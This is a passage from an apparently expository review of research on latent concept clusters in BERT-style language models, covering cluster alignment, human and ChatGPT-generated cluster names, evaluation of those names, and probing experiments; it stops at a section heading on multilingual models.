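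The clusters are evidence that linguistic categories no longer determine how the upper layers group words after fine-tuning. This is a narrower claim than the team's statement that linguistic knowledge "largely vanishes from the higher layers", because a probe might still recover the parts of speech, just as probes recover inflection from layers with few grammatical clusters. Earlier probing studies cited by the team found that fine-tuning alters the upper layers without erasing a model's linguistic knowledge, although another probing study found a decline in the final layers.

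*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2022) suggests how clusters can change so much while information survives. In experiments on five tasks, fine-tuning increased the distances between examples with different labels but largely preserved the original arrangement of the data points. For example, a cluster of adjectives might contain "brilliant", "funny", "dull" and "tedious". If fine-tuning moves the positive words away from the negative ones, the cluster splits in two, even if "brilliant" stays as close to "funny" as before. The strict matching rule may then count the original cluster as lost, although most of the local structure is intact.

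### Clusters tied to one output class

If the upper layers reorganize around the task, some clusters should contain only words from examples of a single class. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* tested this using the labels of the training sentences. It called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from sentences labelled positive, and applied the same rule to the negative class. All other clusters counted as neutral.

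In the pre-trained models, every cluster was neutral. After fine-tuning on film reviews, positive and negative clusters appeared in the final layers of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. These clusters are unlikely to be due to chance, because the probability that at least 19 of 20 independent occurrences come from the same class is about 1 in 25,000 when the labels are equally common. The comparison with the pre-trained models is even stronger evidence, since they processed the same sentences and produced no such clusters.

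However, the team clustered the same sentences they had used for fine-tuning. A model can partly memorize the labels of its training examples, which would make the clusters look more closely tied to a class than they would be on new text. Clustering held-out sentences would have been a stricter test.

Negative clusters dominated BERT's last two layers, while positive clusters were more common in ALBERT. To test whether this imbalance reflected a bias in the predictions, the team ran the three models on 37,000 random sentences. BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-RoBERTa 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. ALBERT's slightly lower rate is consistent with its larger share of positive clusters, but it still labelled most sentences negative. The number of clusters for a class therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often a model predicts that class.

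Hate-speech detection also produced clusters tied to one class, but MNLI did not. A single word can be good evidence that a review is positive or a post is abusive, but whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two relate, which a list of words can't represent. The team suggested that a matching rule for pairs of concepts might find task-specific groups in MNLI too.

The team also used the class-specific clusters to attack the classifiers. They placed a word from a negative cluster in front of a sentence that the model had judged positive and checked whether the prediction changed. A cluster's score is the share of its word-and-sentence combinations that changed the prediction. They averaged the scores of the five clusters most strongly tied to a class. The table gives the results for clusters from layer 12, in percent.

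| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.4 | 44.7 | 59.3 | 8.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 43.0 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 9.6 |
| ALBERT | 77.2 | 70.9 | 91.5 | 0.0 |

The team took these results to mean that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words. The film-review results support this, since one extra word at the start shouldn't usually reverse the verdict on a whole sentence. The hate-speech results are harder to interpret. Adding a slur to a harmless sentence can make it abusive, while adding a harmless word to an abusive sentence leaves it abusive, so a good classifier would show the same asymmetry.

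The attack is also weak evidence that the model uses the clusters. It changes the input text without directly editing the model's vectors, so it tests the words in a cluster rather than the grouping. Strongly negative words from an ordinary dictionary might work just as well, but the team reports no such comparison.

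## Reading the clusters that match no category

In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues compared, between 28% and 56% of the clusters matched no human-defined category. Some of these combine separate categories, such as countries and the adjectives for them. Some have a clear meaning that no category covers, and in others nobody can find anything the words have in common. A program can help identify the combinations, but people have to read the rest.

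### Combinations of known categories

A cluster of countries and their adjectives, such as "France" and "French", can match no category because it mixes two part-of-speech tags, proper noun and adjective. If a cluster of 20 words has nine countries, nine adjectives and two unrelated words, each tag covers only 45% of it, but together they cover 90%. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants.

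Sajjad and colleagues counted how many part-of-speech tags it takes to cover 90% of a cluster. The table gives the percentage of each model's clusters by the number of tags needed. The last column repeats the share of clusters that matched at least one category in any scheme.

| Model | One tag | Two tags | Three tags | Four to six tags | Total | Matched any scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
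| BERT-cased | 13 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 47.2 |
| BERT-uncased | 16 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 48 | 50.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 65 | 66.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 24 | 23 | 18 | 5 | 70 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 50 | 50.1 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 52 | 51.6 |
| XLNet | 17 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 42 | 43.6 |

One to three tags explain 60% and 65% of clusters in the two multilingual models, but only 38% to 45% in the five English models. The team's conclusion that combinations of three categories can explain a majority of clusters therefore holds only for the multilingual models.

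The totals are also strangely low. Few clusters can need seven or more parts of speech, so the table should include nearly every cluster. But the totals are only 42% to 70%, within 2.4 points of the share of clusters that matched any scheme. The most likely explanation is that the team counted tags only for clusters that had already matched something, such as a WordNet category. If so, the counts show how often matched clusters mix parts of speech, but they don't cover the unmatched ones.

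The results for coarse tags are better evidence. After related tags were merged, 27% of BERT-cased's unmatched clusters matched a merged tag, which means that they had been mixtures of closely related categories. For the other models, the figure is between 21% and 34%. Including mixtures of more distant categories, such as nouns and adjectives, would raise the share of clusters that are mixtures.

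### Meanings that no scheme lists

Dalvi and colleagues give a cluster of compound words as an example of a group that matches no category but is easy to interpret. In their best-known example, the separate clusters for percentages and sums of money both matched the tag for cardinal numbers. Alignment tests only whether a cluster fits inside a category, so a program gives these two clusters the same description. Someone who read only the unmatched clusters would also miss the difference between percentages and sums of money.

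According to its label, the money cluster contains numbers that come after a currency symbol or before a word ending in "-illion". BERT may therefore be able to separate the two groups of numbers using only the neighboring symbol or word, without understanding money.

Dalvi and colleagues also report that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but their list of labels has none for flying animals. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's page for the resulting dataset shows birds under the label for land animals. BERT may well have grouped the birds, but the annotators didn't give them their own label. The published examples of sea animals include salmon, trout, crabs, squid, oysters and a snail, so "seafood" would fit about as well.

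### How people judged the clusters

Dalvi and colleagues picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer at random and gave them to three annotators. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They answered two questions:

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Can it be combined with its sibling, the cluster beside it in the merge tree, to form a meaningful group?

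The possible answers were "yes", "no", and "don't know or can't judge". The team then settled any disagreements to reach one answer per question.

Of the clusters sampled, 243 (87.1%) were meaningful. Allowing for sampling error, the figure for the whole layer is probably between 84% and 90%. The sample included clusters that match known categories, so this isn't the share of unmatched clusters that are meaningful. In Sajjad and colleagues' study, about 53% of BERT-cased's clusters matched no known category. Even if all the uninterpretable clusters (12.9%) were among these, about three-quarters of the unmatched clusters would still be meaningful. This estimate is rough, because the two studies used different words and Sajjad and colleagues averaged over layers.

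Agreement was 0.61 on the first question and 0.64 on the second. These are values of Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators agreed on 91.7% of answers to the first question, but most answers were "yes", so chance alone would produce agreement of nearly 80%. The chance-corrected score is 0.61, which is conventionally considered "substantial". But according to the appendix, the team compared each annotator with a consolidated answer derived from the annotators' own answers, so direct agreement between annotators was probably lower. The scores also cover only the two questions, so they don't show whether two people would give a cluster the same name.

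The team didn't ask the annotators to judge random lists of words as a control. People are good at finding connections, so without that comparison it's hard to know how readily the annotators would have called any list meaningful.

### Labels with several levels

The annotators gave each meaningful cluster one or more labels that run from general to specific, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey". A researcher can use the labels to collect every sports cluster or only the ice hockey ones. A cluster of German surnames might have separate labels for title case, proper nouns, last names and German origin.

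Of the 174 labels, 152 are semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. This is weak evidence that BERT's last layer organizes words mainly by meaning, because annotators were instructed to look for a semantic relation before a syntactic one. Semantic labels are also narrower. Wine and removable storage devices each have their own label, while a single label covers all words that open a sentence.

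Answers to the second question supplied names for broader groups. For example, a cluster of US rock bands and its sibling of UK rock bands combine into a cluster of rock bands. The annotators approved about three-quarters of the sibling pairs they saw, which suggests that the merge tree often reflects real relations. But a broad enough name will fit many pairs of clusters, and again there was no control, since the annotators didn't see pairs from distant parts of the tree.

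Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) turned the procedure into a web platform in *ConceptX*, a name Sajjad and colleagues had already given to their method for aligning clusters with categories. The platform uses that method to show annotators any category that a cluster matches, so they don't have to identify plural nouns, for example, by hand. Annotators can also look up unfamiliar words on Google, which should keep them from rejecting some clusters just because they don't know the words. The suggested categories save time but may make annotators less likely to notice finer distinctions. Alam and colleagues credit the BERT annotations to six linguists, while the original paper mentions three annotators. Perhaps three of the six examined each cluster.

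### Groups nobody can interpret

The annotators could not interpret 36 clusters. These may reflect a relation that people don't recognize, but some probably contain vectors that fit nowhere else, because Ward clustering assigns every vector to a cluster.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN, an algorithm without this requirement. It forms clusters only where vectors are densely packed and treats the rest as noise. The team reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, then clustered them for nine models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 45%. It fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones.

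More than half of the tokens therefore belonged to no dense group, but they may still be meaningful. Specht and colleagues required at least 50 tokens per cluster, which excludes smaller groups, and people could interpret 87% of BERT's clusters even though Ward clustering had assigned every token to a cluster. Still, the ungrouped tokens suggest that an uninterpretable Ward cluster needs checks beyond a label before anyone treats it as a concept. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT to name 21 of 26 such clusters, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a plausible name can hide the absence of any concept people would recognize.

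### From 279 clusters to a million labelled words

Dalvi and colleagues wanted a dataset large enough for other researchers to use, so they created BERT ConceptNet by extending the annotated clusters to new text. They labeled the new words with logistic regression because assigning each one to the nearest centroid had worked badly on BERT's irregular clusters.

A small example shows why the shape matters. Suppose cluster A contains the points (−4, −4), (0, 0) and (4, 4), and cluster B contains the same points moved three units to the right: (−1, −4), (3, 0) and (7, 4). The centroids are (0, 0) and (3, 0). The point (4, 4) belongs to A but is closer to B's centroid, and (−1, −4) belongs to B but is closer to A's. Yet the clusters are easy to separate, because the first coordinate minus the second is always 0 in A and 3 in B.

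Logistic regression can learn a rule for assigning a vector x to a cluster. It gives each cluster i a score, wᵢ · x + bᵢ, and picks the cluster with the highest score. It learns the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ from the annotated examples. Choosing the nearest centroid μᵢ is equivalent to picking the highest score μᵢ · x − ½‖μᵢ‖², where the centroid fixes the weights. Both methods draw flat boundaries between clusters, but logistic regression can tilt them to fit long, narrow clusters.

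Dalvi and colleagues then ran the classifier on 2 million new sentences from the same news corpus and kept only labels to which it gave a probability of at least 0.97. This produced 997,195 labelled tokens, or about 2.5% of the text if these sentences were as long as those in the original sample. A strict cut-off makes sense because the annotators had labelled only about a quarter of BERT's clusters, and most new words belong to none of the labelled clusters. It should also raise precision above the 75% that the classifier reached on held-out data. Dalvi and colleagues don't report by how much, so the accuracy of the final labels is unknown.

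The labels depend on context. For example, in a sentence about the football club Arsenal, the word "Emirates", from the name of the club's stadium, has labels for sport and British origin. The groups range in size from 114 tokens for a group of fictional people to 75,166 for one cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly". The version QCRI now offers for download is larger than the paper's, with 219 concepts and 1.7 million labelled tokens.

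Dalvi and colleagues used the dataset to look for neurons, the individual numbers in BERT's vectors, that represent a particular concept. They took 2,748 occurrences of Muslim names and as many random counterexamples, then searched for the smallest set of neurons that could distinguish the two groups. They needed only 19 neurons, compared with 74 for the semantic tag "person", and concluded that the dataset helps find neurons specialized for fine distinctions.

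The comparison favors the names because they include only 106 distinct words, which a probe could partly memorize, and because the 0.97 cut-off had already removed any occurrence that was hard to classify. Such a set should need fewer neurons even if none of the neurons are specialized. Repeating the search with 106 random words would show how much of the difference is due to memorization.

### Clusters that suggest social bias

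One cluster in BERT's last layer groups "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a headline praising welfare staff for uncovering a benefits error, where the word has nothing to do with women. BERT's vector for the surname "Musa", taken from a bare list of footballers' bookings, falls in a cluster of names from the Arab region. Dalvi and colleagues see these clusters as signs of bias. In their poster on the study, *Discovering Latent Concepts in BERT* (2022), they trace the grouping of female roles to the training data.

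The clusters are good evidence that BERT's vectors for these words are similar, but gender may not be the only reason. Mothers, aunts, maids and nannies are also all associated with homes and children. Domestic life would be the better explanation if "father", "uncle" and "butler" were in the same cluster, and gender would be if they formed a separate one. "Housekeeping" may be there mainly because it resembles "housekeeper".

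Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system that decides on loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. Their clusters can't show whether a model would do so, because the researchers didn't have BERT make any decisions. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites some studies that found little connection between bias in a model's representations and bias in its behavior, and others that found a stronger one.

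*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames. When the prompt forced the models to guess a person's social status, seven of them gave significantly more weight to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 percentage points. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, including Gemini, the surname made practically no difference, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link. The study measured associations from the models' answers, so it is only indirect evidence about clusters of vectors.

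Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in the vectors themselves that separates statements by experts from statements by novices. They used it to measure how competent three open models represent a user as being. The measure varied with demographic details even where the reading level of the answers did not. In a hiring task, shifting the vectors along this direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Such a representation can therefore affect a model's decisions. But a deliberate shift may be much larger than the difference that a name produces, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias occurs when the vectors aren't shifted.

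The two studies are compatible, because a model may represent a social association and use it in one task but not in another. A cluster like BERT's female roles is a good reason to test whether a model's decisions rely on the association, but the cluster alone can't show that they do.

### What counts as novel

Dalvi and colleagues describe many of their clusters as novel concepts, and Sajjad and colleagues call a relation novel when the categories in their study don't adequately capture it. Whether a cluster counts as novel in this sense depends on the categories as much as on the model. For example, WordNet arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific, but the alignment used only its broadest groups. The 26 groups for nouns include one for animals but none for birds. Searching the full hierarchy would probably remove many animal, food and vehicle clusters from the list of novel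 concepts, and a list of place names would do the same for a cluster of towns in Germany.

The number of unmatched clusters also depends on the alignment threshold. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, 18 of the 350 clusters from the last layer of CodeBERT, a model of program code, matched no syntactic category at a threshold of 85%, and 36 matched none at 95%. The positive and negative clusters that *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* found after fine-tuning would also count as novel if researchers compared them only with grammatical schemes.

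Most of the annotators' labels, such as ice hockey, wine and Myanmar, name familiar concepts. The interesting finding is that BERT separates these groups without being explicitly trained to. A concept that was new to people would more likely be among the 36 clusters that the annotators couldn't interpret, where it would look much like a group of unrelated leftover words. One way to tell them apart would be to repeat the clustering with different text and a different algorithm. If a cluster reflects a real pattern, it should reappear with new words that fit the pattern instead of breaking up.

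## Naming clusters with a language model

Dalvi and colleagues' annotators examined 279 clusters from one layer of one model. Clustering every layer of several models produces tens of thousands of clusters, too many for a few people to read. In 2023, Mousi and colleagues had ChatGPT name clusters instead, and other interpretability methods now use language models in the same way. But a language model will return a name for almost any list of words, even if the words have nothing in common.

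### From a word list to a name

The team took the same kind of news sample as Sajjad and colleagues and ran it through BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. For each model, they made 600 Ward clusters from each of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer, for a total of 5 × 13 × 600 = 39,000 clusters. QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net* contains all of them, with the names ChatGPT gave them and the sentences that the words came from.

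For each cluster, the team gave ChatGPT a list of words and the instruction "Give a short and concise label that best describes the following list of words". This zero-shot prompt included no worked examples. ChatGPT had added illustrations to its answers with an earlier version of the prompt, so the team told it to return only the label. They also tried asking for three keywords, to imitate the multiple labels that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could give, but the keywords were inaccurate.

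The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0. At this setting the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same list should get the same name every time. A slightly different list, such as one missing a few words, might still get a different name.

Names were more meaningful when the list included each word as many times as it occurred in the cluster. The repetition probably helps by showing which words make up most of the cluster.

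### How people rated the names

Three annotators judged ChatGPT's names for 269 clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud with sample sentences. The table gives the majority answers and the annotators' agreement, again measured by Fleiss' kappa.

| Question | Majority answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| Is the acceptable name precise? | 181 yes, 60 no | 0.34 |
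| How does it compare with the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

The annotators found 90.7% of the names acceptable, and 75.1% of the acceptable names with a clear verdict were precise. The first preprint and the revised version prepared for publication have the same counts, but the preprint uses "accurate" where the revision uses "precise". "Precise" is the better word, because the question was whether an acceptable name also conveys how the words are related. Only 181 of the 269 names, or 67%, were both acceptable and precise, and the low kappa on the second question means the annotators often disagreed about what counts as precise.

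Mousi and colleagues emphasize that ChatGPT's label matched or beat the human label in 75.5% of cases, but most of those cases were ties. Some of ChatGPT's 82 wins were probably easy, because the human labels came from a study by Dalvi and colleagues whose annotators had found 26 of these clusters uninterpretable. ChatGPT named 21 of the 26. If the new annotators preferred a name to no name in all 21 cases, ChatGPT won by only 61 to 58 on the clusters that people had managed to label. The new annotators could also tell which labels were ChatGPT's, since those are ordinary phrases and the human labels are strings of categories.

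ChatGPT matched trained annotators with a tiny fraction of the effort, which is still a good result. But the evaluation covers only one layer of one model. If the same rates held across the whole dataset, nearly 13,000 names would be wrong, missing or imprecise. The true number may well be higher, because lower layers and multilingual models have more clusters based on spelling, and ChatGPT did badly on those.

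### Topical names for grammatical clusters

The annotators preferred the human label for 58 clusters. In eight of these, the words shared a form or a grammatical role but no topic. For example, ChatGPT named a cluster of third-person singular present-tense verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles".

This probably happened more than eight times. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators had given 16.7% of the clusters a lexical label, such as "hyphenated" or "title case", but only 1.1% of ChatGPT's names were lexical. The new annotators must have accepted a topical name for many of the others. Sometimes the topical name was more informative, as when ChatGPT offered "Tennis Scores" or "Football scores" for several clusters that people had labelled only as hyphenated. Other topical names missed what the words had in common, as when ChatGPT named two clusters of words that open a sentence "Sports Terminology"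 and "Numerical data". It could hardly have done better there, because it was given the words without their sentences, and the only clue to their position was a capital letter.

Prompts aimed at grammar corrected many of these errors. One asked ChatGPT for a sequence of letters that the words share, or "NA" if there was none. It corrected every naming error the team had found in clusters based on spelling. For example, it renamed "Superlative and ordinal adjectives" to "Hyphenated, cased & -based suffix". Another prompt asked for a shared part of speech from a standard list of tags. It changed "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix" to "proper nouns", which is vaguer but true, since not all the names began with "Mc".

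These repairs are of limited use because the team already knew from the human labels which clusters needed which prompt. Without those labels, someone naming new clusters would have to run every prompt on every cluster and then choose between the answers. For spelling and parts of speech, the alignment method of Sajjad and colleagues is simpler. The language model could then be used mainly for the clusters that this method leaves unmatched.

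### Missing context and refusals

ChatGPT named a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" when the prompt listed only the numbers, such as 285, 315 and 481. Nothing in the list suggests cricket, but the sentences containing the numbers mention bowlers and a one-day international. When the researchers added ten sentences to the prompt, ChatGPT changed the name to "Cricket Scores". Adding sentences also corrected the names of clusters of sums of money, percentages and baseball scores, which ChatGPT had described as numerical values.

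Adding sentences to the prompt fixed 11 of 40 errors according to the paper's main text and 9 of 38 according to its appendix, so about three-quarters remained either way. For instance, ChatGPT still failed to recognize a cluster of US rock bands and artists. The team left sentences out of the standard prompt to save money and was also limited by how much text ChatGPT could accept, which is much less of a problem with current models.

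Vague names are a bigger problem in a large dataset than in a single example. In a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech, Mousi and colleagues found 17 clusters of numbers in the last layer. Fourteen have names such as "Numerical data" or "List of numerical values", and only three mention prices or money. Someone searching the names would conclude that the model had learned the same concept 14 times. Each name could be acceptable by itself and still leave out what distinguishes its cluster from similar ones.

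In ten further cases, a content filter blocked the request. One of the blocked clusters contained words for crime and assault, and the team also couldn't get a name for racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech. Listing each word only once avoided some refusals. A study of bias often needs these clusters most, so leaving them unnamed would make a model look less biased than it is. Using a model without the filter would solve the problem.

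### The clusters that people could not interpret

Mousi and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success with 21 of the 26 uninterpretable clusters to the amount of text it can process. Their three published examples are "Motorsport Terminology", "US State Abbreviations" and "Education-related terms".

The first two examples support the explanation. An annotator who didn't follow motor racing or know American postal codes could easily miss the pattern, and anyone can check a list of state abbreviations. "Education-related terms" is harder to judge, because a name that broad could fit a cluster of leftover words reasonably well.

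Dalvi and colleagues examined 279 clusters and could not interpret 36, while the later study has 269 clusters and 26 uninterpretable ones. Both numbers are lower by ten, so the ten missing clusters were probably all uninterpretable. If ChatGPT had failed on all ten, its success rate on the uninterpretable clusters would be 58% instead of 81%. QCRI asked people to label these clusters in a separate project, *BCN LLM Concept labeling (Uninterpretable Concepts)*, but the paper reports no agreement scores for them.

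Whether 21 out of 26 is impressive depends on how often people would accept ChatGPT's name for a random list. A researcher could test this by drawing random lists with the same number of words as the real clusters, having ChatGPT name them, and mixing them in with the rest. If annotators accepted 80% of the names for random lists, about 21 successes in 26 would be expected by chance, compared with about three if they accepted 10%. The paper reports no such control, but the *Transformers Concept Net* download contains everything needed to run it.

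### Testing a name on words it has not seen

A stricter test is to check whether the name predicts which other words belong to the cluster. For a cluster of 40 distinct words, it could work like this:

1. Hide ten of the words and have a language model name the cluster from the other 30.
2. Mix the ten hidden words with ten distractors, which are words from outside the cluster.
3. Give a judge the name and the 20 words, and ask which words fit.
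4. Average the share of hidden words that the judge accepts and the share of distractors that the judge rejects. This is the balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

If the judge accepts nine of the ten hidden words and two of the ten distractors, the name scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A name invented for a random list should score about 0.5, since it wouldn't help the judge tell the hidden words from the distractors.

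The score depends heavily on the distractors. The label "numerical data" would score very well for a cluster of percentages if the distractors were random words. If the distractors were sums of money, the judge would accept all 20 numbers and the score would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The neighboring cluster in the merge tree is therefore a good source of distractors. The judge also needs to see the sentences containing the words, or a real cluster of sentence-opening words will fail.

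Researchers have recently run tests like this on sparse autoencoder features, which are active to different degrees on different tokens. Chen (2026) examined one version in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. In this version, a language model reads a feature's name and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. Chen used 500 features of GPT-2 from Neuronpedia, a public website. The language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignored the name and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 0.979.

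The rule works because the test's passages that contain the feature are usually cropped with its strongest activation in the middle, while the marks in other passages almost never fall there. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer had a statistically significant lead. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on that assumption and scored 0.969.

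The language models weren't necessarily using this shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer (16 for each model). But a high score on such a test can't establish that the name is good, because a method that ignores the name can also score high.

Chen then cut passages at random points, which removed the clue from position, and compared real names with shuffled ones. A commercial model predicted how active each of 49 features would be on each token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when it was given the right name, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's name. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The names therefore contain information about the features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of a feature's activity unexplained.

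A judge could sometimes tell a cluster's hidden words from the distractors without using the cluster's name, for example if the hidden words are all capitalized surnames and the distractors are in lower case. A sound test would repeat the judging with no name and with a name from another cluster, and count only the improvement that the cluster's own name gives over both.

A name can pass these tests and still describe something the model never learned. Chen cites Heap and colleagues, who found that these scoring methods also give good scores to sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. A random transformer still gives similar vectors to occurrences of the same word, so a feature may respond reliably to one word and get an accurate name. Clusters from an untrained BERT would therefore be a useful control.

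### How researchers name and score features now

Most current work names neurons or sparse autoencoder features instead of word clusters. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* is an exception. In its user study of 500 clusters, names from language models were often more consistent than human ones. Yu and colleagues also use a language model to explain individual predictions using the clusters involved.

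Naming prompts now usually include context. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the prompt gives the language model the ten passages on which a feature is most active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and the model describes the feature in one or two sentences. This should prevent mistakes like calling cricket scores "Numerical Data". It may also produce names that are too narrow, because the ten strongest examples may not be typical. Showing only the ten words nearest a cluster's centroid could cause the same problem, so it would be sensible to add some from the edges.

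*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this research, reports that the most common automatic score for a name comes from simulation. A second language model reads the name and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity. When OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher. A word either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, so a more natural test for clusters is whether a model can use the name to pick out hidden members.

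Other scores compare the name's wording with a known label or rely on human ratings. The most demanding tests alter the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected from the name. Feldhus and Kopf want more of these tests. They also ask whether language models favor simple groups, such as names of cities, over grammatical relations. ChatGPT's results on BERT's clusters suggest that they do, at least when they are given only a list of words.

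Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that most of the variation in scores comes from choices about how the test is built. The study swapped the language model that writes the names while keeping the scorer fixed, and paraphrased names to test how much the wording matters.

There are no correct answers to compare names against, so *DECODE* (2026) checks whether several independent explanations and scores agree. Three experts used the system to look for faulty names among 16,384 sparse autoencoder features. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a name, but agreement is weaker evidence that the name is right. If language models all tend to name topics rather than grammar, they could give the same wrong name to a cluster of third-person verbs.

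Comparison with human labels has become less reliable too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied systems that explain what the parts of a model do, and found that these systems may reproduce published explanations from memory or by informed guessing. The labels for BERT's clusters have been public for years, so a new language model that gives the same labels may have seen them in training. New clusters made from recent text would avoid this problem.

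### Training probes on named clusters

Labelled examples for probes normally exist only for familiar categories, so Mousi and colleagues used the clusters as a source of finer labels. They took all the occurrences in a cluster such as "Spanish male names", extracted their vectors, and trained a linear classifier to recognize them. They used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for checks during development, and 20% for testing. They repeated this in the other models, using the concepts found in BERT.

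The probes were very accurate. For 17 concepts from BERT's last layer, accuracy on BERT's own vectors was between 0.94 and 1.00. But a probe can score well by memorizing which words are in the cluster, so the team also reported selectivity, which compares each result with one of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For the same 17 concepts, selectivity in BERT was between 0.06 and 0.29. The table gives accuracy and then selectivity for some of them.

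| Concept | BERT | XLNet | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female names and titles | 0.98 / 0.29 | 0.94 / 0.21 | 0.98 / 0.29 | 0.97 / 0.24 |
| Spanish male names | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.94 / 0.37 | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.98 / 0.28 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 0.43 | 0.97 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.14 |
| Verbs for various actions and outcomes | 0.97 / 0.12 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.14 |
| Sports commentary terms | 0.94 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.09 |
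| People and places in the Middle East | 0.97 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.94 / 0.28 | 0.92 / 0.12 |

The probe for people and places in the Middle East has an accuracy of 0.97 in BERT, but a probe with random labels reached 0.91, so nearly all of the accuracy could come from recognizing individual words. For female names and titles, random labels gave only 0.69, so there is more reason to think that those vectors share a property.

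With two equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so even a perfect probe can't have a selectivity much higher than 0.5. By that standard, 0.29 is respectable and 0.06 is very low. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a similar selectivity of 0.26 for parts of speech, but it had to choose among 45 tags, which makes random labels much harder to guess.

Small differences in selectivity mean little because the test sets are small. For "Islamic terminology" in BERT, selectivity was 0.30 on the development examples and 0.15 on the 85 test examples. Almost all of that gap comes from the probe's accuracy on random labels, which was 0.70 on the development examples and 0.85 on the test examples. The table's large differences between models for "LGBTQ+" are also uncertain, since the cluster has only 15 distinct words.

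The high accuracy on random labels suggests that the same words appear in both the training and test sets, because no classifier can predict a random label for a new word. Keeping all occurrences of a word in one set would be better. Success in BERT is also less informative than success in the other models, because the clusters came from BERT's own vectors, and vectors that Ward clustering has grouped together are likely to be easy for a linear classifier to separate from the rest.

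The team also looked for neurons that respond to particular clusters in the copy of BERT that labels parts of speech. They ranked each neuron by its average activation on a cluster minus its average on a random set of words. On average, 36% of the top ten neurons for a single adverb cluster were also in the top ten for all adverbs combined. Two random sets of ten from BERT's 768 neurons would share about 1%. Testing whether some neurons specialize in, say, adverbs of time would also require measuring the overlap for random groups of adverbs of the same size. If that overlap were much higher than 36%, cluster size alone probably wouldn't explain the result for the real clusters.

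Neither the probes nor the neuron rankings test the names. A probe learns which vectors are in the cluster, so it would be just as accurate if ChatGPT had named the cluster wrongly. The probe for the cluster named "Verbs for various actions and outcomes" scores 0.97 in BERT, although that name would fit most English verbs. A researcher could test the name and the probe together by collecting new words that fit the name, such as Spanish male names that weren't in the cluster, and checking whether the probe accepts them and rejects Italian male names.

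## Multilingual models, decoder-only models and models of code

Most of the early studies clustered representations of English words from BERT and similar models, which process a whole sentence at once. Researchers have since applied the method to models trained on many languages, models that process text only from left to right, and models of program code.

### Measuring whether languages share clusters

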